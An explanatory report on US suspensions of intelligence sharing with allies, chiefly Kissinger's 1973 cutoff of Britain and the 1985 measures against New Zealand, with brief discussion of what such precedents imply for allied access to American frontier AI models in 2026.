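# US suspensions and threatened cutoffs of intelligence sharing with close allies, and what they imply for allied access to frontier AI

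## How allies receive US intelligence and US AI, and who can stop the supply

The United States shares intelligence with many friendly states. Its closest partners are Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes, a partnership that grew out of Anglo-American codebreaking in the Second World War. In the 2020s these states also came to rely on American companies for frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Both supplies depend on Washington's consent. Washington has several times stopped or restricted the flow of intelligence to a friendly government, or threatened to, to punish or change a policy. Britain faced this during the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 and again in 2020 over the Chinese company Huawei. New Zealand faced it after its 1985 ban on nuclear ships, and Ukraine in March 2025 and, in disputed circumstances, in October 2026.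 Washington also twice withheld access to AI in 2026. A US order in June closed Anthropic's newest models to foreigners, and in the autumn Washington asked that new models not go to British government testers.

A "cutoff" is any deliberate halt, whole or partial, in the supply of US intelligence or AI to an ally. A "suspension" is a cutoff that the government ordering it presents as temporary. The cases matter now because Britain, more than any other ally, has to decide how far it can rely on privileged access to American AI, and its intelligence relationship with the US is the nearest thing to a precedent.

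### What the United States shares, and by what routes

Raw intelligence is unprocessed material, such as an intercepted call or a satellite photograph. Finished intelligence is an analysed report written for officials. A former official interviewed for *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman 2025), a study for a Washington think tank, valued raw material because it lets agencies check each other's work. An ally that sees only the finished report has to trust both the American judgement and the American choice of what to leave out. The South Korean press, for example, has claimed that when North Korea landed commandos from a submarine in 1996, Washington withheld detailed intelligence to avoid raising tensions.

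Signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, is the oldest part of what the five countries share and still the core of it. They share satellite imagery almost as freely. At the end of the day, British analysts at RAF Wyton, an air force base in eastern England, hand a task to colleagues in Washington or St Louis, who pass it on to Canada, Australia and New Zealand before it returns to Wyton. Missile warning is a narrower service, and Europe has no ready substitute for it. The Contrarian's *Transatlantic Intelligence Sharing Is Under Pressure* lists satellite-based early warning among the capabilities for which Europe still depends heavily on the United States. Missile warning also loses its value fastest, because a launch alert is useless if it arrives after the missile, while an imagery report can still be useful a day late.

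Intelligence sharing between the United States and its allies is lopsided. Byman cites a 2017 report that 90 percent of the intelligence Australia received through the Five Eyes came from the United States, and a 2016 study that traced 85 percent of South Korea's signals and imagery intelligence on North Korea to the same source. Nobody has published a comparable figure for Britain, which collects a good deal of its own intelligence. But a senior British intelligence official told Byman that the American intelligence budget exceeds Britain's combined spending on defence, aid, diplomacy and intelligence.

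US intelligence reaches allies by several routes. Liaison officers sit in each other's headquarters. Some sites have mixed staff. Americans and Australians work together at Pine Gap, the listening station near Alice Springs, and British Defence Intelligence designed its "Pathfinder" facility at Wyton to hold Five Eyes personnel. Allies also have access to US computer networks. Britain and Australia have special access to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret material, and according to The National Interest's *After 75 Years, the Five Eyes Intelligence Alliance Remains a Mystery*, Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, has direct access to the computer systems of its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA). British and American work is so closely combined that officials in London and Washington who read a signals report seldom know which country produced it.

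This integration makes it hard to cut an ally off completely. An official can stop a briefing or close a database account in an afternoon, but separating two signals agencies that share traffic and stations would take far longer. The US would also lose intelligence in places where it relies on a partner's coverage. Integration has limits, though. Byman found that Five Eyes officers posted inside US agencies must often work in separate parts of the office.

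*International Partnerships* (2023), a report by the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, which oversees the British agencies, describes a presumption in favour of passing all signals intelligence to the other four Five Eyes members, so that withholding is in many instances the exception. The chief of the Secret Intelligence Service, traditionally the most reticent of the British agencies, told the committee much the same about the service's own practice. The committee also noted that Britain remains free to withhold intelligence. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) recounts reports that in late 2025 Britain and Canada stopped giving the United States intelligence about drug boats in the Caribbean, because they believed that American strikes on the boats broke international law. Allies can therefore cut off the United States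 too, although an American cutoff does more harm because the United States supplies more of the intelligence.

Working habits may also weaken the effect of a political order to stop sharing intelligence. *5 Myths About the Five Eyes* (Vucetic and Ben Jaffel, 2026) observes that daily cooperation continued despite repeated threats from the Trump administration, including a 2025 threat to remove Canada from the partnership during a tariff dispute. It attributes this to loyalties among professionals who share a workplace. That is plausible, but its example of officials resisting pressure is the FBI's refusal to dismiss its own staff, which is weak evidence of how an NSA officer would respond to a lawful order to stop sending reports to London.

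### What the UKUSA Agreement promises

The written basis of the partnership is the UKUSA Agreement on signals intelligence, which British and American representatives signed on 5 March 1946, according to NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*. Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand joined in 1956. GCHQ and the NSA kept the text secret until 2010, when NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) called it the continuing foundation of the two countries' work together. Privacy International (2018), a British campaign group, pointed out that the most recent public version dated from 1956. People outside government therefore have to rely on terms about seventy years old to learn what the two sides owe each other.

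Those terms are generous. The declassified file published as NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955) contains a draft revision of October 1956, which officials of the two agencies had agreed informally. Under its fourth paragraph the parties exchange the products of six kinds of work on foreign communications:

- collecting traffic
- acquiring communications documents and equipment
- analysing the pattern of traffic
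- breaking codes
- decrypting and translating
- gathering information on how foreign communications are organised

An appendix also commits each side to supplying its raw traffic, finished product and technical material "continuously, currently, and without request". Under another appendix, each side's liaison officers normally have unrestricted access to the parts of the other's agencies that produce the intelligence.

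Either party may ask to exclude some *products* from the exchange, but the other must agree. A party may withhold information about *methods and techniques* without agreement when its "special interests" require, provided it notifies the other party and describes what it is withholding well enough, in its own opinion, to convey the significance. In both cases the parties say they intend to keep exceptions to "the absolute minimum". An annexure on Australia and New Zealand is looser. It governs exchanges between the NSA and a signals centre in Melbourne that Britain, Australia and New Zealand staffed jointly, and it lets either agency withhold material at its own discretion in "special circumstances".

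Under the agreement's twelfth paragraph, the parties may end all or part of it by mutual consent. Either party may also end the whole agreement alone, at any time, on notice, if it considers that in its best interests. The paragraph sets no minimum notice period, so a government could lawfully withdraw tomorrow. But the text gives it no right to stop part of the intercepts for a month to apply pressure, and imposing such a partial cutoff on Britain without its agreement would be a breach.

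If a US cutoff breached the UKUSA agreement, Britain would have no legal remedy. None of the thirteen paragraphs of the main text provides for arbitration, compensation or a court. Scholars tend to play down the agreement's formality. Vucetic and Ben Jaffel describe it as a set of memoranda, and *The Phantom Eye* (Battersby and Ball, 2023), a study of New Zealand's part in the Five Eyes, calls it more "an arrangement" between intelligence organisations than an alliance between nations. The named parties are two interdepartmental boards, one American and one British, but according to a cover letter to the 1956 draft, its new opening paragraph commits both countries as a whole and not just the bodies on the boards. Lawyers could argue over whether that makes the agreement a treaty, but the answer would change little for a British minister facing a cutoff. The United States can end its obligations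 by giving notice, and there is no tribunal to hear a complaint about what it did before they ended. Britain can protest, appeal to US officials who want the exchange to continue, or withhold intelligence of its own.

The agreement is also narrower than people often assume, because its second paragraph limits it to communications intelligence. Allies share satellite imagery, missile warning and reports from human sources by custom or under other arrangements, whose terms are mostly secret.

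### Originator control and NOFORN

Under originator control, an ally that receives intelligence may not pass it on without the consent of the state that supplied it. The 1956 draft applies this rule to both parties. Intelligence may go to outside countries only if the American and British boards both approve, and neither party may give a Commonwealth partner items produced by the other's agencies without the other's consent.

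Suppose the NSA intercepts a Russian order moving missile units towards the Polish border and marks its report for release to the Five Eyes. The British prime minister can read the report and British forces can plan around it, but Britain may not pass it to Poland, a NATO ally, until the Americans agree. If the Americans refuse, Britain can tell Poland only what it has learned from its own sources. The United States can therefore stop intelligence from reaching a country it does not supply directly, and can make its closest allies take part in a cutoff whether or not they approve.

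The marking NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", applies earlier in the chain. It bars release of a document to any foreign person or government, so in the example the British would never see the report. Under American rules, agencies are supposed to use restrictive markings as little as possible. But Byman found that analysts use NOFORN by default, because they risk punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. One foreign intelligence official described seeing information that their own service had given to the Five Eyes come back marked NOFORN.

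This everyday friction makes cutoffs harder to study. When reports stop arriving, the cause may be a White House order or, just as easily, a missing label. The recipient often cannot tell which, and an administration that does not want to admit to a cutoff can exploit the doubt.

### Who in Washington can order a halt

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the 18 US intelligence organisations, sets the rules for sharing most intelligence in its directive *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*. Agencies may share intelligence with foreigners only when doing so fits US security and foreign policy aims and when they can expect an identifiable benefit to the United States. Sharing should serve a specific purpose and should generally be "limited in duration". These conditions contrast sharply with UKUSA's language of unrestricted exchange,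 and they give an official who wants to stop sharing enough justification to do so.

Three levels of authority can do it.

**Agency heads** decide whether to release what their own organisations produce, acting through disclosure officers they appoint. The director of the NSA or the CIA can therefore reduce what an ally receives without anyone else's permission, and disclosure officers can do the same on a small scale. One foreign intelligence officer complained to Byman that a four-star general may order the release of everything, but a junior official in another office who notices a missing label can still block it.

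**The Director of National Intelligence** sets the guidance that all the agencies follow, can change or end it, and settles disputes between them. An order to cut off one country or one subject across all agencies would therefore most naturally come from the director. Jay Clayton has held the post since 3 August 2026, according to ODNI. The Atlantic Council cites allegations that his predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard, ordered agencies in 2025 to withhold details of the Russia–Ukraine peace talks from Five Eyes allies. If the allegations are true, she needed no public announcement or vote in Congress to do so.

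**The president** has authority over both. The directive rests on a statute and on executive orders, and a president can rewrite the orders. It also allows the director to authorise releases in response to policy set by the National Security Council, which the president chairs. A president who wants to stop the supply can instruct subordinate officials to do so.

The directive does not cover classified military information, which the Pentagon releases under separate rules. This matters most to a country at war, because an order to the civilian agencies would not by itself stop a military command from sharing targeting data, and a military order would not stop the CIA from sharing intelligence. Half of the 18 US intelligence organisations are in the Defense Department. The directive gives the ally no standing. An agency that refuses a release must explain why in writing, but only to the American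 office that made the request. The directive does not require anyone to warn or consult the foreign government.

### How foreigners use US frontier models

Access to American AI takes three main forms, which differ in who holds the working copy of the model. The most common by far is hosted access, in which the model stays on computers that its provider controls, and the user sends it questions or tasks over a network and receives the results. A British hospital, bank or ministry that uses a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google normally works this way. The provider can end the service at once by closing an account or withdrawing a model from a country. If a separate cloud company runs the computers, it can also end the service at once. The US government can force the provider to cut off access with an export-control directive, an order under export law that forbids supply of a named item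 to foreign persons, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. Putting the servers in Britain would not prevent a cutoff while an American company still controlled the model.

A few government testers get access to AI models before release. One is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before the public can use them. This access is usually hosted too, with the company opening an unreleased model to the institute's staff for a limited time. Companies grant it by agreement, since British law gives AISI no power to demand an unreleased model from an American developer. A company can decline to renew the arrangement, and Washington can press it to do so. Such pressure was behind the dispute over British testing in autumn 2026. A cutoff at this stage doesn't interrupt service for ordinary British users, but the British government loses early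 knowledge of what a new model can do, including what hostile actors could do with it.

Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it on their own computers if they have enough of them. Some developers publish weights for anyone to download, but the leading American companies keep those of their strongest models to themselves. A company can refuse to hand over a copy, and the US government can forbid the transfer. Once Britain has its own copy, neither can switch it off remotely, but they can withhold later versions, and the British copy will then fall behind.

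US rules on classified documents make nearly the same distinction. Showing a foreign official a report without leaving a copy is "disclosure", and giving them a copy to keep is "release". Nearly all of Britain's access to the best American models is disclosure in this sense.

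## Britain during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war

On 9 August 1973 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told the president by telephone that he was cutting the British off from intelligence they received in Washington. The order came out of an argument about European diplomacy and had nothing to do with the Middle East. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel two months later, on 6 October. The cutoff is easy to confuse with events during the war, because London and Washington quarrelled badly over the Middle East that autumn, and some historians believe Kissinger stopped the intelligence a second time.

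### The "Year of Europe"

Britain joined the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, in January 1973, and its prime minister, Edward Heath, wanted to act as a full member from the start. On 23 April Kissinger announced a "Year of Europe" and proposed that the United States and the Community sign a Declaration of Principles covering defence, trade and money together. Robb's history of Anglo-American relations in the 1970s, *A strained partnership?* (2014), argues that Nixon wanted to stop the Europeans from bargaining hard over trade while relying on American troops. British officials, especially in the Treasury, feared that Washington would use the troops as leverage to win economic concessions.

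Heath's government then gave Washington the wrong impression of how Britain would handle the project. In March, Burke Trend, the cabinet secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant, agreed with Kissinger that the two countries would work on it privately, but Heath told his cabinet that Britain should cooperate only after consulting its Community partners. Robb found that Heath was fully briefed on Trend's meetings but never had him correct the misunderstanding. After the French learned of the private talks and objected, Heath told Nixon that Britain would pass the contents of their discussions on the declaration to every Community member, while the Community's own discussions would stay closed to the Americans.

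Kissinger had thought of Britain as a confidential partner, but now anything he told London would reach Paris. On 30 July he warned Trend that if old friends behaved like this, Washington would treat them as it treated Luxembourg. He demanded the British records of talks with the other Europeans, and Trend handed them over as a one-time exception.

### The order of 9 August

Kissinger complained to Nixon that the British had briefed the other Europeans during Trend's visit without telling Washington beforehand, according to the *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between President Nixon and the President’s Assistant* in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States* series. He said he was therefore "cutting them off from intelligence special information they are getting here". He planned to present this as a reassessment of all liaison relations and have the agency heads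 carry it out so that it did not come from the White House. Nixon called the quarrel "a passing thing". Kissinger agreed that it was a phase, in which "we just have to show our teeth".

Kissinger gave Nixon a security reason as well as a punitive one, saying there was no sense in giving the British information that they could then "market in Europe". But Britain had promised its partners only the content of diplomatic talks, and Kissinger did not accuse it of leaking American intelligence.

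He also named no category of intelligence. "Special information they are getting here" most naturally means material that American agencies gave to British representatives in Washington, rather than the whole exchange between GCHQ and the NSA under the UKUSA Agreement. Some later accounts describe a broader cutoff. Air Mail's *The Real Special Relationship*, a review of Michael Smith's book on the two countries' secret services, says Kissinger decreed that the CIA and the other agencies should halt cooperation with their British counterparts. Robb writes in his main text that the United States suspended its existing intelligence and nuclear cooperation, but he concedes in an endnote, which is the safer guide, that the sources do not make clear which areas stopped.

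The Americans evidently did shut down some part of the intelligence relationship. Robb cites as evidence a letter that the British diplomat Richard Sykes wrote on 13 August, four days after the telephone call. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers, met four times in August and September to discuss what the Americans had done. These meetings suggest that the order had been carried out. James Callaghan, foreign secretary in the next government, still referred to the 1973 cancellation in a letter to the prime minister in July 1975.

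Washington's pressure on London that summer went beyond intelligence. Britain's nuclear deterrent consisted of American-designed Polaris missiles carried on submarines, and London wanted American help to modernise them. In a note of 26 July, quoted in the State Department's guide to the American documents, *United Kingdom, 1973–1976*, Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt advised against sending a message on the subject while the quarrel continued. In August the new US defense secretary, James Schlesinger, postponed a meeting with British officials about the upgrade, saying he had not had time to read his papers. Robb found that Schlesinger had arranged the delay with Kissinger. On 15 August Kissinger also asked the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, to stop giving the British special information about international monetary talks.

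Within a month, Britain gave way on procedure but not on substance. Heath wrote to Nixon in early September promising close bilateral contact. Sykes told Sonnenfeldt what Britain intended to do at a Community meeting in Copenhagen, and London dropped its plan to give its partners full records of its talks with the Americans. But the draft declaration that the Community delivered on 19 September kept economic, political and security matters separate, when Kissinger's whole purpose had been to link them.

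Nobody can say how much of this was due to the loss of intelligence, because Kissinger applied all the pressures at once. The nuclear delay probably mattered more. A 1970 report to Heath had described the British deterrent as "entirely dependent" on continued access to American information and material. Britain could manage for some weeks without certain American intelligence reports, but no other supplier could keep the Polaris upgrade safe and on time.

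### Neutrality, the arms embargo and the reconnaissance flights

Kissinger, secretary of state since September, at first tried to keep the war separate from the summer's quarrel. The Nixon Library's *TELCON Lord Cromer* (1973) is a transcript of his call to the British ambassador on the afternoon of 6 October. Kissinger gave Cromer his reading of events, for the prime minister only, and said he hoped the two governments would work as closely as they had in September 1970. He added that whatever the situation was in Copenhagen, it did not apply to the eastern Mediterranean.

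The goodwill lasted about a week. Heath wanted Britain to stay neutral, largely to protect its oil supply, more than 60 percent of which came from Arab states. His government stopped arms deliveries to both sides. That denied Israel ammunition and spare parts for its British-made Centurion tanks, although Cromer later maintained that the Arabs had lost more by the embargo than Israel had. Britain also declined to propose a ceasefire resolution that Kissinger wanted in the UN Security Council, because President Sadat of Egypt had told the British that he would have China veto it. When the United States began flying weapons to Israel, Kissinger never formally asked to use British airfields, because the British had made it plain that he should not.

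The dispute closest to intelligence was over reconnaissance. The US Air Force wanted to photograph the battlefield, and the British bases in Cyprus were ideally placed. Robb writes that Heath refused because he suspected the Americans would pass the results to Israel. Cromer gave a different account when he met Schlesinger that November. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said that Britain had approved a flight by the SR-71, a high-altitude spy plane, and that the Americans had chosen not to make it. Schlesinger did not deny this, but replied that Britain had attached two conditions. He accepted as standard the condition that Britain receive the results. He called the condition that the United States not share them with Israel "non-standard" and said Washington need not accept it.

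The two accounts may describe different requests, since the memorandum does not identify the base. Either way, "restrictions" describes what Britain imposed overall better than "refusal" does. A 2011 University of Warwick summary of work by Richard Aldrich, the historian of GCHQ, also uses "restrictions" and presents them as Heath's retaliation for the August cutoff. That is possible, but Heath's neutrality and concern for Britain's oil supply were reason enough, and Cromer insisted to Schlesinger that British policy had been the same before the crisis as during it.

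Although the Americans owned the aircraft and the cameras, Britain controlled a runway, and could use it as leverage to try to impose something like originator control on the photographs. But it could not stop the reconnaissance altogether. By 24 October Kissinger and Schlesinger were discussing a flight for the next day, and Kissinger remarked that they had got away pretty well with the last one.

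### Whether Kissinger ordered a second cutoff

Robb believes that Kissinger halted intelligence cooperation again in late October and around the end of November. The later date came after the Community's members declared their support, on 6 November, for UN Resolution 242, which they took to require Israel to leave the land it had captured in 1967. Kissinger was then negotiating between Israel and the Arab states and thought the declaration undercut him. Robb relies on an earlier history by Catherine Hynes for the October halt, and on Aldrich's book on GCHQ and a State Department paper for the later one.

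Kissinger was certainly angry enough to order a cutoff. On 24 October he had lunch with Schlesinger, the CIA director William Colby and Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973), he calls the British jackals and blames them for the lost ceasefire. When Schlesinger asked what they should do with the British, Kissinger wanted London told that Washington was asking itself "what remains of our special relationship". Robb, using another published version of the conversation, quotes Colby as saying that the British could not have a special relationship and do what they were doing. Colby's remark is missing from the Ford Library's redacted copy. Nobody orders a cutoff in the released text.

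The timing is also a problem for Robb's account, which treats the lunch as partly a response to British criticism of the American nuclear alert. The lunch ended at 2.42 in the afternoon, but the alert was set off by Leonid Brezhnev's letter suggesting that Soviet troops might go to Egypt, which reached Kissinger that night. At about one o'clock the next morning, Kissinger telephoned Cromer and told him about the alert and the letter. He told no other European ambassador what the letter contained. This is hard to reconcile with a general halt to intelligence ordered on the day of the lunch, though Kissinger could have kept confiding in Cromer while stopping the agencies' reports.

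Five days later the State Department listed sixteen ways to punish Britain, in rising order of severity. Springsteen, the acting head of the European bureau, sent the list to Kissinger in *Possible Pressure Points on the U.K.*, a paper with a covering memorandum. The first option was a formal complaint to Cromer. Harsher ones included open support for Spain's claim to Gibraltar and noise rules that would keep Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, out of American airports. The harshest, ranked above ending nuclear cooperation, was to cancel all intelligence exchange. According to the paper, this would hurt Britain badly in electronic and satellite intelligence, but it would also end all defence cooperation between the two countries. Springsteen warned Kissinger that harsh measures were more likely to bring retaliation than a change in British policy.

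Robb cites this paper for the later halt, writing that Kissinger accepted the case against a long punishment and chose a short one. The paper contains no decision, and its drafters listed a complete end to the exchange as something Washington might do in future. A smaller stoppage could have been under way without their knowledge. Cromer's meeting with Schlesinger in November is better evidence against a halt. While defending British policy on the SR-71, Cromer "paid tribute to the intelligence exchange which had taken place during the crisis". This may have been diplomatic courtesy, but he had no need to raise the subject if the exchange had just failed his government.

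The State Department still withholds all four pages of a top secret telegram, number 11720, that its London embassy sent with the highest urgency. The telegram probably dates from the first week or so of the war, because the embassy sent number 11901 on 15 October. It might concern the flights, the ceasefire or intelligence.

The documents released so far indicate that Kissinger ordered the halt in intelligence sharing in August, as part of the quarrel over Europe. A second halt in the autumn is possible but unproven. If there was one, it was limited enough that the British ambassador praised the intelligence exchange a few weeks after the fighting ended.

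### Whether the agencies obeyed

Middle East Eye's *British diplomats probed Kissinger on possible use of force against Saudis*, a report on released British papers, states that the CIA and the NSA largely ignored Kissinger's order. The claim is hard to test because the August transcript records Kissinger's intention but not what either agency then did. An article on E-International Relations makes the milder claim that the flow of information from the two agencies "temporarily slowed down".

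A slowdown fits the other evidence better than a complete halt or open defiance. The British noticed enough to hold repeated meetings about it, yet Cromer spoke warmly of the exchange that autumn, and Robb writes that intelligence cooperation continued throughout the year. The agencies most likely held back some material, perhaps the reports they normally passed to British representatives in Washington, while continuing the routine exchange of intercepts. Nothing released so far shows whether the CIA or the NSA complied more fully. If Robb quotes Colby accurately, the head of the CIA, at least, was not defending the British by late October.

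No document gives an end date for the August cutoff either. Britain made its concessions in the first week of September, and on 6 October Kissinger was confiding in Cromer again. That suggests the cutoff lasted weeks, probably less than two months.

The agencies had practical reasons to delay the cutoff, since the NSA shared stations with GCHQ and relied on its coverage. Springsteen warned more broadly that punishing Britain would erode the government's working relationships "at all levels". Kissinger wanted the agency heads to carry out the cutoff so that it would not look like a White House decision. This made evasion easier, because those officials had the most to lose from the cutoff and he could not easily complain in public if they did it badly.

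### Coercive linkage and the repair of 1974

Nixon and Kissinger used "linkage" to mean tying one subject to another in negotiations, as when they made progress on trade with the Soviet Union depend on its conduct elsewhere. The historians R. Gerald Hughes and Thomas Robb extended the term to Britain in *Kissinger and the Diplomacy of Coercive Linkage in the “Special Relationship”*, arguing against a common view among scholars that intelligence and nuclear cooperation were separate from political disputes. The August transcript shows they were right about Kissinger's intentions, because he stopped sharing intelligence with Britain, or tried to, over a diplomatic offence.

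Their case that the pressure worked is weaker. The August pressure won procedural concessions that were easy for Heath to make, because he had wanted some kind of declaration all along. Britain still remembered that pressure clearly during the war, but it gave Kissinger almost nothing he asked for. Its largest concession came in February 1974, after Washington had already begun to repair the relationship.

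The British foreign secretary, Alec Douglas-Home, made the first move in late November, when he wrote to Kissinger that the United States was the "lynchpin" of British foreign and defence policy. On 17 January 1974 Nixon approved American help for Super Antelope, the planned upgrade to Polaris, and told Cromer the same day. At the end of the month Heath sent John Hunt, Trend's successor as cabinet secretary, to talk to Kissinger about oil. Heath wanted to keep the visit secret from his Community partners, whose right to be consulted had started the quarrel, but Kissinger mentioned it to a television journalist.

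Arab producers had by then cut their output, and the price of oil had at least trebled since the start of October. Kissinger wanted the consumer countries to respond together, while France wanted the Community to settle its own policy first. At a conference in Washington that opened on 11 February, Britain and every other Community member except France sided with the Americans. Kissinger had threatened to outbid everyone for oil if the joint response failed, and he had tied the defence of Europe to its success. But Robb found that he never threatened intelligence or nuclear cooperation with Britain over it. Heath also had strong reasons of his own to agree, because a bidding war for oil would have damaged an economy already short of coal during a miners' dispute.

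Heath lost office after the February 1974 election. Kissinger met the new Labour prime minister, Harold Wilson, and his foreign secretary, Callaghan, in London on 28 March. Middle East Eye reports that Britain let American U-2 spy planes operate from Cyprus after the ceasefire, but according to Aldrich, friction over reconnaissance flights lasted until the summer.

Washington used the threat again on Wilson's government to discourage cuts in British defence spending. By 1976 Wilson had decided that the Americans were bluffing about their security cooperation and largely ignored them. Robb thinks Wilson judged the threat correctly but underestimated how far the cuts had lowered Britain's standing in Washington, which hurt Callaghan when he needed support for a loan from the International Monetary Fund later that year. E-International Relations reports that the episode still worried John Major's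 government in the 1990s, when London and Washington disagreed over the war in Bosnia and a BBC journalist, Sheena McDonald, claimed that the Americans had briefly cut off intelligence to Britain in late 1994.

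## New Zealand after its 1985 nuclear-ship ban

In February 1985 the Reagan administration wanted its punishment of New Zealand to be seen, especially by allies with anti-nuclear movements of their own, whereas Kissinger had tried to pass off his order against Britain as a routine review. The administration cancelled military exercises, cut back intelligence sharing and, the following year, suspended its promise to defend New Zealand. New Zealand kept its ban on nuclear ships anyway, and some of the restrictions lasted more than twenty years. But its signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), stayed in the Five Eyes throughout, and the United States kept supplying it with intelligence.

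### The refusal of USS Buchanan

The United States, Australia and New Zealand had been allies since 1951 under the ANZUS treaty. In July 1984 New Zealanders elected a Labour government under David Lange, which had promised to keep out nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. Most voters saw no conflict between the promise and the treaty. *Friendly Fire*, a history by Hensley, an official who travelled with Lange, reports polls in which about three-quarters of respondents firmly supported ANZUS and just as many opposed nuclear weapons in the country's harbours.

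The US Navy would say which of its ships ran on nuclear power, but it would neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons. James Morton, then political counsellor at the American embassy in Wellington, explained why in an interview published by ADST, an archive of US diplomats' recollections. Rearming a ship takes a long time, so the Soviet Union would gain an advantage from knowing that a ship had no nuclear weapons aboard. An exception for New Zealand would also have weakened the rule elsewhere, because once the Navy had said that some ships were unarmed with nuclear weapons, people would draw conclusions from its silence about the rest. New Zealand could not find out which ships carried nuclear weapons, so its ban shut out every ship capable of carrying them.

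The two governments looked for a way around this. Jon Glassman, who became the State Department's country director for Australia and New Zealand in 1985, told ADST of a plan to resume visits gradually, starting with the least contentious ships. Washington proposed the destroyer USS Buchanan. Glassman recalled that Wellington seemed ready to accept until Lange met opposition from Labour MPs. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, the government refused the visit because the ship might carry nuclear weapons. The White House's *United States Policy toward the New Zealand Government* (1985) dates the decision to 4 February and states that New Zealand would not admit the ship unless the United States declared it free of nuclear weapons.

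The US Navy did not need to visit New Zealand, but Washington cared about the precedent the ban set. Richard Teare, the US embassy's second-ranking diplomat, told the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that the country was out of the way and took extra fuel to reach.

### What Washington said it would stop

The Pentagon moved quickly, and on 14 February it drew up a list of 47 exercises, visits, meetings and exchanges that it could act on. The list, now in the Reagan Library's *ANZUS* folders on intelligence, ranged from a large land, sea and air exercise in Australia to a summer exchange of three midshipmen. The Pentagon wanted to cancel or postpone nearly all of these activities, or hold them without New Zealand. American personnel serving with New Zealand's forces, and New Zealanders serving with American forces, would finish their tours and go home without being replaced.

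The United States handled intelligence separately. New Zealand was then eligible to receive American military intelligence classified up to top secret, and the Pentagon left the future of that access to a study by the intelligence agencies. President Reagan's guidelines to the Pentagon, in the Reagan Library's *ANZUS* folders on port access, covered exercises, visits, personnel exchanges and arms sales but did not mention intelligence. In a memo to Reagan dated 21 February, Secretary of State George Shultz listed the measures already taken and those planned next. Censors have blacked out one item in each list, and either could concern intelligence.

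On 25 February the White House sent out the policy Reagan had approved. The United States would curtail its military and other ANZUS ties until New Zealand changed its policy, but it would impose no economic sanctions. The next day Glassman and a senior colleague, William Brown, read the measures to Lange in Los Angeles.

Glassman and Lange gave different accounts of what Lange heard. Glassman recalled a "comprehensive cut-off of intelligence". The Los Angeles Times' *Lange Says U.S. Cuts Back New Zealand Military Ties* reports that Lange told the press that day that Washington would curtail raw military intelligence but had promised to keep sending whatever it thought important for New Zealand's own security. Lange had a political reason to play down the damage, but Glassman was speaking at least twelve years later, and a presidential directive of October 1985 fits Lange's version better.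 The directive, the National Security Council's *U.S. Policy on the New Zealand Port Access Issue*, kept in place American "adjustments" in military, intelligence and other cooperation, which suggests something short of a complete halt.

### What stopped and what went on

Later writers, whose accounts Battersby and Ball compare, disagree just as sharply. Jeffrey Richelson and Desmond Ball wrote in 1990 that intelligence from American agencies "virtually ceased". Richard Kerbaj, in a 2022 book on the Five Eyes, says the flow shrank but continued. Corey Pfluke claims that it was New Zealand that withheld intelligence, but no other writer in the comparison supports this, and the GCSB's own figures contradict it.

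The best evidence is the GCSB's top secret annual report for 1985–86. Lange left copy number one of sixteen among his papers when he died in August 2005, and Archives New Zealand gave it to a newspaper by mistake, as the NZ Herald reported. The US Embassy Wellington (2006) did not dispute that the report was genuine, and noted in a cable to Washington titled *Lange's Last Laugh* that it covered cooperation with the NSA.

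In the report, the GCSB's director, Colin Hanson, called relations with the Americans "a mixed state of official cautiousness and private cordiality". The NZ Herald reported that the United States was sending less intelligence, yet the number of intelligence reports reaching the GCSB from overseas rose by 33 percent in a year. That figure covers all the partners, so the British, Australians and Canadians may have made up for the American reduction.

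But the Americans certainly continued to supply raw intercepts. *New Zealand Espionage History* (Schneier, 2006) reproduces press extracts from the report. The NSA provided the intercepts behind 171 GCSB reports on the Solomon Islands, Fiji, Tonga and international organisations in the Pacific. Another 238 reports, on Japanese diplomatic cables, drew on traffic from the NSA and GCHQ. New Zealand's own listening station at Tangimoana, on the North Island, intercepted 165,174 messages that year, about 37,000 more than the year before, and the GCSB continued to share what it collected.

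In July 1985, French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour. The GCSB then asked the NSA and GCHQ to monitor certain telephones in Paris, according to the same report, cited in Filer's *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War* (2019). The GCSB would hardly have made this request if Washington had expelled it from the partnership five months earlier.

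The opening chapter of Hager's *Secret Power* (1996), which draws on accounts from GCSB staff, describes the same continuity. A few days before the Los Angeles meeting, the GCSB's liaison officer at NSA headquarters rang Wellington to say that his position was safe. An NSA officer on a three-year posting to the GCSB stayed on as its head of policy and planning until 1987. Hundreds of overseas reports still arrived every day, but without the usual markings showing their origin and destination. Hager believes that Washington removed the markings so that nobody could produce an American report as proof that New Zealand had escaped punishment. They quietly returned once the public argument had died down.

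The United States also restricted signals intelligence. Filer, who had access to an unpublished history by Hanson, writes that it significantly reduced New Zealand's access. He also cites a 2014 dissertation whose sources said that the NSA had asked the other partners to remove American content from what they gave New Zealand. Hager says that the loss was much smaller and that most of the flow continued. The disagreement is hard to settle, partly because the missing markings would have made it difficult for GCSB staff to tell which reports were American.

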